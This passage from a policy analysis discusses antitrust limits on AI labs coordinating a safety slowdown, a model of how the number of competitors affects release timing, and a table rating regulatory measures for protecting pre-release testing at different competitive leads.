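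American companies face a legal obstacle to agreements among themselves. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Dario Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety. Sam Altman had said that safety work need not wait for a waiver.

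US antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict trade, but it allows them to reach similar decisions separately. Public support for a slowdown is therefore weak evidence of an agreement unless the companies also coordinated. A joint promise to delay every new model by two months would carry more legal risk, because it would keep products from customers. An agreement on how to test for a dangerous ability should be easier to defend, because each company could still choose its own launch date.

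Most antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Their caution is reasonable because companies could use safety talks to protect profits or shut out a new competitor. In their guidance, regulators could specify which test results companies may share and whether they may agree on a minimum testing time. A law that required the tests would remove most of the need for an agreement.

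Competition policy can also affect safety in the opposite direction. In Qi's model, more competitors mean earlier releases, because the companies that do not come first have to split the rest of the market. By Qi's formula, four companies would release after 0.11 units of time, compared with 0.38 for two. This assumes that the first company keeps 70% of the market however many rivals it has. If extra competitors also reduced the winner's share, the effect would be weaker. A binding test standard would limit the damage without requiring the government to protect a duopoly.

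### How the measures compare at different leads

The ratings below are the author's judgements of how well each measure would protect two months of testing. They assume the measure was in place before the lead began. With a twelve-month lead, most developers have little reason to skip the tests, so even weak measures may be enough.

| Measure | Twelve-month lead | Three-month lead | Two-week lead |
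|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure with fines of $1–3 million | Useful | Weak | Very weak |
| Yearly outside audits | Useful | Weak | Very weak |
| Enforced testing standard for all close rivals | Strong | Strong | Moderate, because the follower can overtake by cheating |
| Compulsory delay with the model frozen | Weak | May backfire | May backfire |
| Compulsory delay with repairs allowed | Useful | Moderate | Moderate |
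| Deposit of at least 40% of the first prize | Strong | Strong | Moderate, because the certifier faces intense pressure |
| Shared profits between companies | Useful | Moderate | Moderate |
| Monitoring of rivals' computing power | Strong | Moderate | May cause a rush |
| Auditors inside the company all year | Strong | Moderate alone, strong with a standard | Moderate with a standard |
| US-China agreement on testing time | Moderate | Weak | Very weak |
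| Antitrust guidance for labs | Useful | Moderate | Weak |

The standard and the deposit get the best ratings for a three-month lead because they change what a developer gains or loses when it decides. Both need auditors who can detect a breach within days. The US-China agreement gets a low rating because even if inspectors caught one government cheating, the other could not easily punish it in time.

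Monitoring computing power becomes less useful as the leading lab's lead shrinks. Inspectors can tell a lab with a twelve-month lead that it has time to finish its safety tests, but accurate inspectors would have to tell a lab with a two-week lead that it doesn't have enough time.
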